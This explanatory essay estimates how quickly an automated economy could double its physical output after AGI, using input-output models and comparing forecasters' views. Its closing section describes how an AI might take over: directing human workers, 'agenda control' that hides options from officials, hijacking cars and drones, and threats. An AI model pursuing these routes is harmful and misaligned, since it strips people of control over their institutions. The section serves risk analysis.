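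### How input-output tables work

The input-output tables that Binder used for his task inventory record what each industry buys from every other in a year. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

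Imagine an economy with only two industries and no labour costs. Steelworks use machines to make steel, and machine factories use machines to turn that steel into more machines. The figures in this example are invented.

| Industry | Machines it holds | Steel it uses up each year | Output each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | $100 | none | $50 of steel |
| Machine factories | $100 | $50 | $100 of machines |

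Suppose a tenth of all machines wear out each year. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and $80 add to the stock of $200, so the stock grows at a rate of 80/200, or 0.4 a year. New machines start work at once and help make the next ones, so growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.4, or about 1.7 years. The owners have to divide the new machines equally between the two industries, because the machine factories would run out of steel if they got all of them.

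With hundreds of industries, the same balance has to hold for every product:

output = amount used up in production + replacements for worn-out equipment + *g* × stock needed to produce at that level

The Von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate, *g*, at which all industries can keep growing together if people consume nothing and owners reinvest everything. John von Neumann's calculation also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

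### The rate for the United States

*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses 2017 data for 398 American industries. It assumes that robots and computers replace all the workers, but that every industry keeps its 2017 production methods. The table gives the annual growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets.

| How hard the plants work | Free labour | Robots and chips at expected cost | Robots and chips at ten times that cost |
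|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| At full capacity in their present shifts | 0.77 (0.9) | 0.72 (1.0) | 0.42 (1.7) |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.85 (0.8) | 0.79 (0.9) | 0.46 (1.5) |
| Every hour of the week, without stopping | 1.38 (0.5) | 1.26 (0.55) | 0.69 (1.0) |

The third row is what the series calls emergency utilisation, because governments run factories this way in wartime. At the expected costs, the economy would double in under 11 months. An automated economy would probably fall between the last two rows, since robots could maintain machines faster than human crews can, but the machines would still have to cool down.

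At emergency utilisation, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthen the doubling time from under 11 months to 18. Binder says such an increase would not change the growth rate significantly, but this is a large change. Even so, 18 months is far shorter than the decades that physical output now takes to double.

The tenfold case is also a rough test of how much weak hardware matters. In the worst of the repair examples, robots worked at a third of human speed and broke down every week, and repairs left about 41 percent of the fleet's time for other work. With charging breaks included, an economy would need about nine times as many of these robots as it would if they worked nonstop at human speed. The tenfold case is just enough to cover that, excluding the cost of spare parts.

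The cost of computing is more uncertain. The expected cost relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a computer needs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second to match a human brain. At that figure, one server with eight AI chips could replace over a hundred workers. But the plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the requirement could be far more than ten times as high.

The fastest-growing economy would have a very different mix of industries from today's. Construction would make up about 20 percent of output instead of 5, machinery 17 percent instead of 1, and metals almost 7 percent instead of 0.6. Robot factories would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent. Binder's task inventory sorts the jobs in this economy. Tables for other rich countries give similar growth rates.

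### Production methods for an economy without people

Binder's assumption that production methods stay fixed is probably too cautious, because people designed those methods around human workers and their wages. Binder expects considerably faster growth once methods can change, even without new technology. The simplest saving is to leave out what only people need, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With construction times that an AGI might achieve, leaving these out raises the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

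Other savings are less certain. An AGI might run every factory almost as well as the best ones. It could also build cheap equipment that wears out sooner. Durability matters less in an economy that doubles every year, because a machine that lasts 30 years would do most of its work after it had become a negligible part of the economy. Cheap robot labour might also make old production methods attractive again. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per ton, and the cost of machinery is what limits growth here.

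Combining these changes gives a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The upper half of that range depends heavily on the old methods. It is reasonable to compare a ton of aluminium from 1947 with one from 2017, but for most machinery the calculation has to compare the inflation-adjusted value of goods that changed a great deal in between.

### Why the first doubling is slower

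The two-industry economy could grow at full speed from the first day because it started with the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops, hospitals and offices to do the same, and too few factories that make machines.

A simple model shows how much time this costs. Suppose investors put a fixed share *s* of the present economy's yearly output *Y* into a separate automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If *K* is that sector's capital and *g* is its growth rate, *K* increases at a rate of

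*K*′ = *gK* + *sY*

After *t* years, the sector has capital worth (*sY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1). If it takes *v* dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year, the sector's output is *K*/*v*. The total doubles when the automated sector produces as much as the whole of the present economy, which happens at

*t* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gv*/*s*)

The United States now invests about 13 percent of its output in buildings and equipment. That is roughly the most that could go to the automated sector, because most other industries produce things that sector could not use. With *s* = 0.13, *g* = 0.6 and *v* = 3, *gv*/*s* is about 13.8, and *t* is ln(14.8) ÷ 0.6, or 4.5 years. The table gives results for other growth rates and shares.

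| Share of present output invested | First doubling if *g* = 0.6 | First doubling if *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 15 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 23 years |

At the higher growth rate, investing 130 times less initially less than triples the wait, because the automated sector soon supplies most of its own investment. Halving the growth rate delays the first doubling more than halving the initial investment does, especially when that investment is small.

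The second doubling is faster because by then half the economy is automated. In the first row, with *g* = 0.6, it takes 1.8 years. An AI could become self-sufficient before the first doubling if the automated sector contained every industry it depended on. After two years, the sector would produce 17 percent as much as the present economy.

Binder also built a fuller model with 71 industries and no separate automated sector. A planner sets each industry's output and investment to make the economy grow as fast as possible while consumption stays at today's level. Machinery and metal production double within months, because the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need expensive plants. Every other industry uses energy, so the output of utilities is probably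 the best single measure of the economy's size.

If new plants worked from the moment investors paid for them and every plant ran day and night, utilities would double in 2.4 years, quadruple in 3.8 and reach eight times their present size in 4.9. At current working hours, these would take 4.3, 6.2 and 7.7 years. Free labour would cut the doubling time only from 4.3 years to 4.1, so running plants around the clock would speed growth much more than cheaper robots would.

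Taking over existing buildings would not help much either. Even if builders could recover nearly all the materials and equipment in them, the first doubling would come at most a few months sooner, because people still use most of what exists and houses can't be used to make steel. Shulman's plan to convert car plants to robot production could still work, but this suggests it would do little to speed up the construction of power stations, which takes longest.

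The model's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year. That roughly agrees with Denain and Rivière's estimate that suppliers could make enough parts for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. But the model treats a robot as a mixture of machinery, electronics, car parts and electrical equipment. Gearmakers are a small part of its machinery industry, so the model cannot show a shortage of planetary reducers, the part that would run out first in their study. If a gear shortage delayed robot production, some of the planned factories would have no workers.

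### Construction lags and saving

Construction lags also slow growth. If equipment that the economy pays for today starts work only after a lag of *L* years, and *a* is the growth rate without any lag, a one-industry economy grows at the rate *g* that satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

With *a* at 0.79, a one-year lag on all equipment and buildings reduces growth to 0.49 a year, and a two-year lag reduces it to 0.37. The faster an economy could otherwise grow, the more a given lag slows it. If better methods doubled *a* to 1.58, a one-year lag would hold growth to 0.75, only about 50 percent above 0.49. Binder's faster production methods would therefore raise growth much less without faster construction.

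The lag is usually shorter than the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. If a factory takes a year to build and the owner pays for it evenly throughout, the average dollar is spent six months before the factory is finished. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that the Colossus data centre took 122 days to build, but that one to two years is typical and very large centres take one to three. With even spending, the typical range gives a lag of six months to a year.

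Growth also depends on saving, since people would probably want to consume part of the growing output. In the two-industry economy, if they took half of the $80 of additional machines each year for their own use, growth would fall from 0.4 to 0.2. The table shows how long utilities would take to double and quadruple in the 71-industry model at emergency utilisation. In every case, consumption stays at or above today's level.

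| Share of output reinvested | No lag: double / quadruple | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 2.4 / 3.8 years | 4.1 / 6.0 | 5.6 / 7.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 / 4.5 | 4.3 / 6.6 | 5.8 / 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8 / 6.6 | 5.3 / 8.5 | 6.7 / more than 10 |

In the most plausible cases, the first doubling takes about four to five years. With 30 percent saving and a one-year lag, it still takes less than seven. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent does not speed up growth further, because growth then depends on how fast the industries that make machinery and buildings can expand.

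A half-year lag corresponds to projects that take about a year, which is near the fast end of current practice. Denain and Rivière found that car plants outside China typically take two years or more, which would put much of the West nearer the last column. An AGI could speed up planning and permits, and robots could build through the night, but neither would exist in large numbers when the first projects began.

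### Forethought's estimates of robot doubling times

Forethought reached a similar growth rate in two other ways. One compares the output of American manufacturers with the value of their factories and equipment. In 2022, they added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital (the note prints both figures in billions). At that rate, they would need about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Forethought expects AI management to make factories two to four times as productive, which brings the estimate to a year or less.

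The other estimate starts from how quickly a robot could pay for itself. Forethought assumes that a humanoid costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, because it works day and night and matches the most productive people. It would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the factory for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, they would have to earn back the cost of new factories much faster, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Replacing human engineers and managers with AI would cut the cost of each robot, perhaps by half, and lower the estimate to about a year or less.

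The manufacturing estimate leaves out the capital of the mines, power stations and building firms that factories depend on. It also counts food and medicine, which cannot serve as equipment. On the other hand, the capital takes two years to produce its own value without compounding. If owners put each new machine to work immediately, the same figures would give a doubling time of about 1.4 years.

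The agreement between Forethought and Binder is weaker evidence than it looks. Binder was one of two people who suggested the manufacturing comparison to Forethought, and both calculations use data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies. The robot estimate is more independent, but Forethought trusts it less. Forethought's note is also inconsistent, giving a doubling time on the order of a year in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

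Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at some stage, so a single product can grow that fast. But those industries could draw materials, power and labour from the rest of the economy, while a whole economy has to supply its own.

### What the models leave out

All of these estimates start when machines can already do every job in the industries that matter, so they exclude any time engineers spend on better hands or more durable joints. They also leave out a start-up period in which investors decide what to build and contractors learn to use robots. However, growth could be faster than estimated because companies will probably have automated a good deal before AGI arrives, and some industries will already have expanded to supply them.

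The economists Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm will normally switch a task from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself brings no gain in productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people do. If robots match human costs one task at a time, growth might speed up over many years rather than jump suddenly, with no clear point from which to count the four to five years in Binder's model.

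The planner is also idealised, because it knows years ahead what every industry will need and never builds a factory that turns out useless. Real investors would compete for the same machine tools, and some would guess wrong. An AGI could plan better than they do, but it would control the whole economy's investment only after something like an industrial takeover. The times in the table are therefore closer to the shortest that 2017 methods would allow than to a forecast.

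The model also covers only the United States and holds trade at its present level, so American factories have to make all the additional machinery. A country that already makes more metal and machine tools would have less to build before it could grow at full speed.

In an introduction to a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo makes the more general criticism that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is (*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, 2026). This is fair, because the growth rates depend on full automation and heavy investment, and the input-output tables contain no evidence about whether either will happen. *The AI Industrial Explosion* partly concedes the point, describing a forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen, which "may be right". But growth could also stay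 slow after full automation if governments limited it or owners consumed most of what the machines produced.

### Chips, oil and metals

Computer chips are the most serious candidate for a bottleneck that the tables would miss. The most advanced chip plants take years to build and depend on a few very complex machines for printing circuits. Chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy would need, so Binder's model treats them as a modest cost, and a planner could allow for long waits by ordering more chips earlier. This works only if spending more makes chip production expand faster. The electronics industry as a whole can double its output while the few factories that make the best chips fall behind.

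The number of chips needed depends on how efficient the AI is. At Carlsmith's central estimate, replacing 100 million workers would take fewer than a million eight-chip servers. If the requirement were a hundred times higher, it could take close to 100 million, and chip supply might well limit how fast the economy could grow. Some robots could run on small controllers with older chips, which would ease the shortage. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves the matter open, accepting that chips, robots and vehicles "could be more constraining" than energy because they have longer supply chains.

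The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises the broader objection that the world doesn't have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. That may be true, but growing thirtyfold takes almost five doublings. The objection has little bearing on the first one or two, and after that the economy could be using different resources.

Oil would run short first. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that producers have extracted about half of all recoverable oil and that about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's capital stock with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and making it five times as large would take at least 2,500 billion, more than remains. There is enough gas for several more doublings and enough coal for even longer, though burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

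An economy could switch to electricity instead. At costs projected for 2030, the Von Neumann rate would be 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, compared with 0.79 for the present energy mix. Four hours of storage would not power a steelworks through a winter night, so growth on a dependable solar supply would be slower still. In the simple model above, cutting *g* from 0.6 to 0.4 would delay the first doubling from 4.5 years to 5.8. Energy would slow the build-out more than most of the robot problems in the tenfold case, but only by about a year.

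Metals would slow growth less. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much again, from poorer ore. Each ton would then need about 1.4 times as much mining equipment. But mining is only about 1 percent of US output, and poorer metal ores together would lower the growth rate by about 0.02 a year. Some rare metals are harder to replace. To get enough dysprosium for heat-resistant magnets, miners would have to dig up 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths, most of which nobody would want, and this would be expensive but would not stop growth.

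### Demand, regulation and slow adoption

An economy that doubles every year or two would soon produce far more than people now buy. But Binder argues that bringing everyone to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or over three doublings. During the build-out, factories would mostly make machines for other factories. Demand could still limit growth if the owners expected too few customers once the build-out ended. It would not limit an AI that had taken control of production and wanted the machines for its own purposes.

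Regulation could have a larger effect. Governments could refuse permits for power stations, ban robots from certain jobs or limit how fast companies expand. Binder expects such rules to slow growth but not to prevent it, because a country that allowed automation would soon outproduce its rivals. Suppose two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years, the first would produce more than twice as much as the second.

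This reply is strongest if many countries could automate independently. If they all needed advanced chips from the same few factories, a small group of governments could hold the others back. Binder argues that agreements would be hard to maintain because countries would always be tempted to break them. But even a temporary agreement could add years to the delay, and the models can't be used to estimate how many.

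Companies may also be slow to adopt new technology even when nothing prohibits it, because they have to find uses for it, rearrange their work and replace equipment that still functions. Binder thinks AGI would spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring it would resemble hiring a skilled worker more than learning to use a new machine. He adds that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few years of slow adoption would be "a rounding error". That is reasonable for predicting the date of an industrial explosion, but not for predicting the delay after AGI. If adoption took three years and the first doubling then took 4.3, the total would be 7.3 years, about 70 percent longer than in the model.

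## How long do forecasters expect the delay to be, and why do they disagree?

Published estimates range from about a year to 50 years, but they aren't directly comparable because they start from different points. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that factories would be making a billion humanoid robots a year within about a year of the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than any person. Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is 50 years from 2026.

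Most other forecasts fall between these. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* and related blog posts, Brooks gives dates for particular machines. In a 2025 podcast, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI extrapolated current trends to economic growth of about 10 percent a year by 2035. The table also includes the production estimates of Todd and of Denain and Rivière.

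| Forecaster | Counts from | Counts to | AI assumed | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | A billion humanoids a year | Superintelligence directs every step | About 1 year |
| Todd | Car companies start converting plants | A billion humanoids a year | Good enough to run useful robots | Under 5 years |
| Denain and Rivière | Robots become able to do most manual work | 5–10 million humanoids a year | Able to run robots, while people manage the expansion | 3 years |
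| Binder | AGI | Physical output doubles | AGI without superintelligence | Several years |
| Cotra | January 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Whatever exists by then | Possibly 5 years, more likely than not 10 |
| Sevilla and Edelman | 2025 | Growth of 10 percent a year | Current trends continue | By 2035 |
| Brooks | Fixed dates | Dexterous robot hands generally available | Ordinary progress | 2030 at the earliest, 2040 at the latest |
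| Lee | A prototype with a person's physical abilities | 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots | Not stated | 10–20 years |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI | Perhaps clever enough by 2036 | Median 50 years, under 10 percent within 20, 10–20 percent never |

Wesney (2026) reports in *Futures of Intelligence* that the median date for "general AI" on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was July 2033. This is a forecast of when the delay might start, not of how long it would last.

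### Start dates and endpoints

A forecast counted from today includes the wait for AGI, so subtracting that wait roughly converts it to a delay counted from AGI. Cotra's even-odds date is early 2036, and Lee's is about 2076.

| If AGI arrives | Years left until Cotra's date | Years left until Lee's date |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of 2028 | 8 | 48 |
| At the start of 2030 | 6 | 46 |
| In mid-2033 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

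If AGI arrives in mid-2033, Cotra's date implies a shorter delay than the roughly four years Binder expects electricity generation to take to double, although her headline figure is more than twice as long. Counting from mid-2033 gives only a rough estimate of the delay, because an early AGI would probably bring both forecasters' dates forward. Cotra also doubts that regulation, company culture or physical bottlenecks would hold up adoption within the AI industry for more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

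Forecasts that include the wait for AGI also go out of date when software improves faster than expected. Wesney cites an analysis of AI benchmark results from 2022 to 2025, which found that AI experts and professional forecasters had systematically underestimated progress. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner, but it provides little evidence about robot hardware such as gearboxes.

The endpoints differ too. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that an industry could cross on the way to full automation:

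- Adequacy: the machines could keep producing something if all the people left, however badly.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow the industry down more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only gets in the computer's way.

Cotra warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. Self-sufficient AI roughly means AI that is adequate at everything AI depends on, which Cotra describes as needing millions of bodies. Kokotajlo's endpoint of a billion robots a year is much more distant. If output doubled every eight months, going from ten million robots a year to a billion would take about four and a half years.

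Kokotajlo also assumes a much more capable AI than Binder does. Kokotajlo counts his one year from superintelligence, while Binder counts from AGI. If superintelligence arrived two years after AGI, Kokotajlo's one year would be three years by Binder's count.

None of this explains the gap between Cotra and Lee, who answered the same question in the same conversation. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. If it did, about 40 years of his 50-year estimate would be physical delay.

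### Are the bodies good enough?

Cotra thinks the main problem with today's humanoids is their controllers, while Lee thinks it is their bodies. In their conversation, Lee suggests that robots might need a completely different technology. He says nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, even though aeroplanes are more sophisticated than birds in some respects. The human body may have similar advantages over steel and plastic, such as fingers that heal.

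Whether this matters depends on how much industrial work requires physical skills that robots lack. Binder expects companies to rebuild factories to suit machines, much as airlines built runways for planes that couldn't land on branches as birds do. Old pumps and crawl spaces are harder to adapt.

Brooks is one of the best-known sceptics about robot hands, but his date for dexterous ones is much earlier than Lee's date for self-sufficiency. In 2018 Brooks predicted that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040. He doesn't expect an affordable robot that can get around almost any American home before 2035. In 2025 he said the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He assumes ordinary research throughout, so these dates could be too late if AGI arrived in 2030.

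If robot hands arrive by 2040, other delays must account for the remaining 36 years in Lee's median. Brooks would attribute those years to slow deployment. He argues that even software usually takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes longer, and that no technology has reshaped the world economy without at least 50 years of large-scale use. His examples include electrification and shipping containers, which people had to install and learn to use. An AGI would presumably need less time to learn, but someone would still have to install the machines.

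Forecasters also disagree about reliability. Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies matched human ones and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as volume grows, but said this would not solve the problem of robots that need frequent repairs. He has no comparable trend for how quickly breakdowns become rarer, and today's humanoids have not been in service long enough to establish one.

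### Knowledge that is in no textbook

Even with good robots, an AI might not know how to run the plants. Lee imagines that everyone who works in the chip industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because so much of the industry depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and facts that people learned on the job and never wrote down.

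Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge, but Lee questions whether they have a reason to. He expects that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks and employ people mainly to deal with machines that need fixing, so replacing those workers would save wages without making the plant much faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips, can supply, and new plants in America struggle to find trained staff. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, and suggests that the difficulty of passing on Taiwanese expertise may be limiting their construction. If he is right, companies could make a lot of money by capturing that expertise.

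The incentive is weaker for the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, such as a firm that makes one kind of valve. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of these suppliers' work, much as very broad training taught language models to write code, essays and history answers at about the same time.

Lee's thought experiment is also harsher than most takeover scenarios, because in it the experts vanish overnight. An AI that ran chip plants alongside human staff for several years could watch them work and ask them questions. Lee allows that some AI might by then have the information the others need. A lack of tacit knowledge would therefore slow the build-out less than it would slow a recovery after people had gone. If an AI did have to rediscover a process, trial and error would take time, because a wafer goes through hundreds of steps before anyone can test the finished chips.

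### How much can intelligence speed up building?

Cotra expects that AI systems that had surpassed people at AI research could learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that automating production would then mainly require deploying the AI and making enough actuators. Such fast learning would remove most of the delay caused by poor robot control, but an AI could quickly learn to use a gearbox without knowing how long it would last.

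She also thinks it possible that a superintelligence could do without ordinary robots by directing people in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee grants that a clever enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades. They disagree about how many experiments intelligence can replace, and nobody has yet observed a superintelligence trying to invent such a machine.

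Kokotajlo's estimate depends on the same question. He guesses that people without superintelligence could, in a wartime effort, multiply robot output tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He then assumes superintelligence would make this about five times faster. According to a summary of an interview with him by the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he expects superintelligent systems to convert car factories and create a robot economy in months. He thinks a robot could be useful in a factory even if it often had to be plugged in, was half as fast at some tasks and wore out after a year.

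He calls these numbers wild guesses. The starting rate is already high. American tank production, one of the fastest wartime cases, grew about 4.5-fold a year. Factories will make roughly 54,000 humanoids in 2026, and reaching a billion within a year would take about 14 doublings, or one every 26 days. Even the fastest builders need at least six months to open a single factory. A superintelligence would therefore have to start thousands of projects at once, including gear factories, and get nearly all of them right the first time.

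### Starship and Waymo

Lee bases his long forecast partly on two machines that already worked when he first wrote about them. One is Starship's delivery robot, which began making deliveries at George Mason University in 2019. By June 2026, Starship was delivering on more than 60 American campuses. It then decided to leave them and move its 1,200 robots to cities, as King reports in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* (2026). Starship Technologies (2026) said it was shifting its focus to grocery chains and hot food.

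In September, *Robot.com and Grubhub Expand Autonomous Delivery to 10 New Campuses* (2026) announced a rival's new services on the kind of site that Starship was leaving. So Starship's history is weak evidence about what robots can do, since the machine worked and Lee himself doesn't think it needed a hardware breakthrough. It is better evidence that a company with a working robot can spend seven years looking for a profitable market. Brooks points out that each delivery still involves at least three people: one to load the food, the customer to take it out, and a remote operator in case of trouble.

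Waymo has grown faster. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, and rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. In September 2026 Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). It had about 4,000 cars in October and reportedly wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). Growing from 4,000 to 20,000 cars in 14 months would mean doubling the fleet about every six months.

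Use of the service has grown more slowly than planned. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But third-quarter rides fell 3 percent from the second quarter, partly because Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months after safety incidents. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

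Waymo's staff also helped its cars remotely about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters. If the rate stays constant, twice as much driving requires twice as many interventions, which supports Lee's view that the last few percent of a job can keep people employed for a long time. An AGI could take over the remote help, which is done at a computer, but it could not shut car doors that passengers leave open, which Waymo now pays gig workers to do.

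Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of precedent. The table starts from 54,000 humanoids in 2026 and shows how long output would take to reach two levels at different growth rates. The first row uses the SpaceX rocket that Brooks gives as an example of very fast growth for a complex technology.

| Growth rate | Precedent | Ten million a year | A billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% a year | Total launches of the Falcon 9 rocket over eight years | 16 years | 31 years |
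| 50% a year | Waymo's rides in California | 13 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every eight months | Humanoid shipments in 2026 | 5 years | 9 years |
| Tenfold a year | Kokotajlo's guess for a wartime effort without superintelligence | 2.3 years | 4.3 years |

The first two rows roughly match Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass use. Both come from companies run by people in ordinary markets, and Waymo also has to protect the public on open roads and win regulators' approval. A robot in a closed factory faces fewer of these obstacles. Brooks also notes that war can speed up deployment, citing Germany's 3,172 armed launches of the V-2 rocket in about eight months. The precedents are therefore a fair guide to how robots will spread before AGI, but a poorer guide to what would happen afterwards, when the same robots would have better controllers and their owners would have much stronger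 reasons to buy more.

### Combining the delays

Suppose engineers need two years to perfect a durable robot, and building enough factories, mines and power stations takes four. The total is six years if construction can't start until the robot's design is ready. But much of the construction, such as building power stations, doesn't depend on that design, so it could start right away and shorten the total.

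Let *D* be the design delay, *A* the time needed for the part of the build-out that can start immediately, and *B* the time needed for the part that requires the finished design. If *B* can start only after both *D* and *A* have ended, the total time is the longer of *D* and *A*, plus *B*.

| Design (*D*) | Can start at once (*A*) | Needs the finished design (*B*) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 4 years | 6 years |
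| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

A design delay lengthens the total only if it lasts longer than the construction that can go on in the meantime. In the last row, five years of design and four of build-out take six years instead of nine, because they overlap by three. Overlapping them is risky, since the owners have to invest before they know that the robot will work.

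Adding up separate delays for touch, heat, batteries and wear would be a similar mistake, because different teams can work on them at the same time. The total delay is then the longest of the separate delays, which is usually longer than their average. Suppose three independent problems are each equally likely to take one year or three. Each takes two years on average, but the expected time until all three are solved is 2.75 years, because the chance that all three take only one year is one in eight.

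### Robots built before AGI

The delay also depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrived now, output would have to double about seven and a half times to reach ten million humanoids a year. If it arrived three years later, and output had doubled every year until then, about four and a half doublings would remain. With doublings every six months after AGI, the wait would fall from 3.8 years to 2.3. Suppliers would also have expanded during those three years, and the design delay would be shorter because manufacturers would have learned which parts fail from thousands of robots wearing out in ordinary factories.

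Cotra expects a short lag partly because AI may take several more years to gain the necessary abilities. By then, Cotra argues, companies will have automated much of the AI supply chain with earlier systems and can quickly deploy the new ones there. If AGI arrived in 2027, much less of the supply chain would already be automated.

Lee also expects a lot of automation before AGI, but mostly by simple machines that still need people beside them, so he treats humanoids as the best warning sign. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they were "not amazing". Cotra would rather have a map of the whole supply chain showing how many people each step still needs, but nobody has published one.

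Humanoid shipments were doubling about every eight months in 2026, but most of the robots shipped in the first half of the year did no productive work. Lee also said he would watch their cost and how easy they are to repair, and dance demonstrations at trade fairs provide little evidence about either.

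## Would an AI takeover have to wait for robots?

An AI without good robots might still be able to take over, because people would go on doing the physical work. How far a shortage of robots would hold it back depends on the outcome:

- Political or military control, in which no government or army could overrule the AI.
- An industrial takeover with human workers, in which the AI decides what mines, power stations and factories do while people operate them.
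- Self-sufficiency, in which the AI could maintain and expand itself if all the people were gone.

Only self-sufficiency clearly requires machines for every physical task. An AI that gave orders through officials or company directors could rely on human workers, as human rulers do. *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux of the American research organisation RAND, describes how people could gradually lose control without any robots being involved. Institutions might automate decisions and remove people from them, or AI systems might in effect become members of the groups that decide. Boudreaux thinks the subtlest route is "agenda control", in which the AI has no vote but determines which options people see. A minister might choose freely among three plans for the power grid without knowing that the AI had left out every plan that gave its data centres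 less electricity.

An AI could get some of its military power from machines that people already own. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a foreign state or rogue AI might one day use a software update to take control of millions of cars, drones and household robots. In their worst cases, the attacker uses these machines to wreck ports and fuel stores. An AI that got its chips and spare parts through those ports would disrupt its own supplies, so it might gain more from threatening an attack than from carrying it out.

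### People as the AI's workforce

In the first stage of Forethought's industrial explosion, AI-directed human labour, an AI would direct workers through their phones, as Shulman suggested. It would also use recordings of their work to improve how whole factories run and to coordinate people on large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Change | Basis for the estimate | Rise in output |
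|---|---|---|
| Ordinary workers perform like the best ones | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | About 2 times |
| Ordinary firms run like the best ones | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average | About 3 times |
| People who lose desk jobs take up manual work | A rough guess | About 2 times |

Multiplied together, these give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. That is probably too high for the first few years, because machines and materials would have to keep up with the workers. A factory that now works one 40-hour shift a week could run at most 4.2 times as long, and many steelworks and power stations already run day and night. Top firms also tend to have better equipment, which an AI couldn't supply just by instructing workers. But even doubling output would help an AI build factories and robots while it still had few robots.

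The first stage needs no new hardware, so in principle it could spread quickly. Forethought expects the pace to depend on regulation and how well people adapt. Workers would have to put up with constant recording and instruction, and they could strike or quit. Governments could restrict the surveillance or require a human manager to approve the AI's orders. The AI would also need some people to be loyal or at least obedient, since a few engineers with access to a data centre's power supply could do it more harm than thousands of welders refusing to work.

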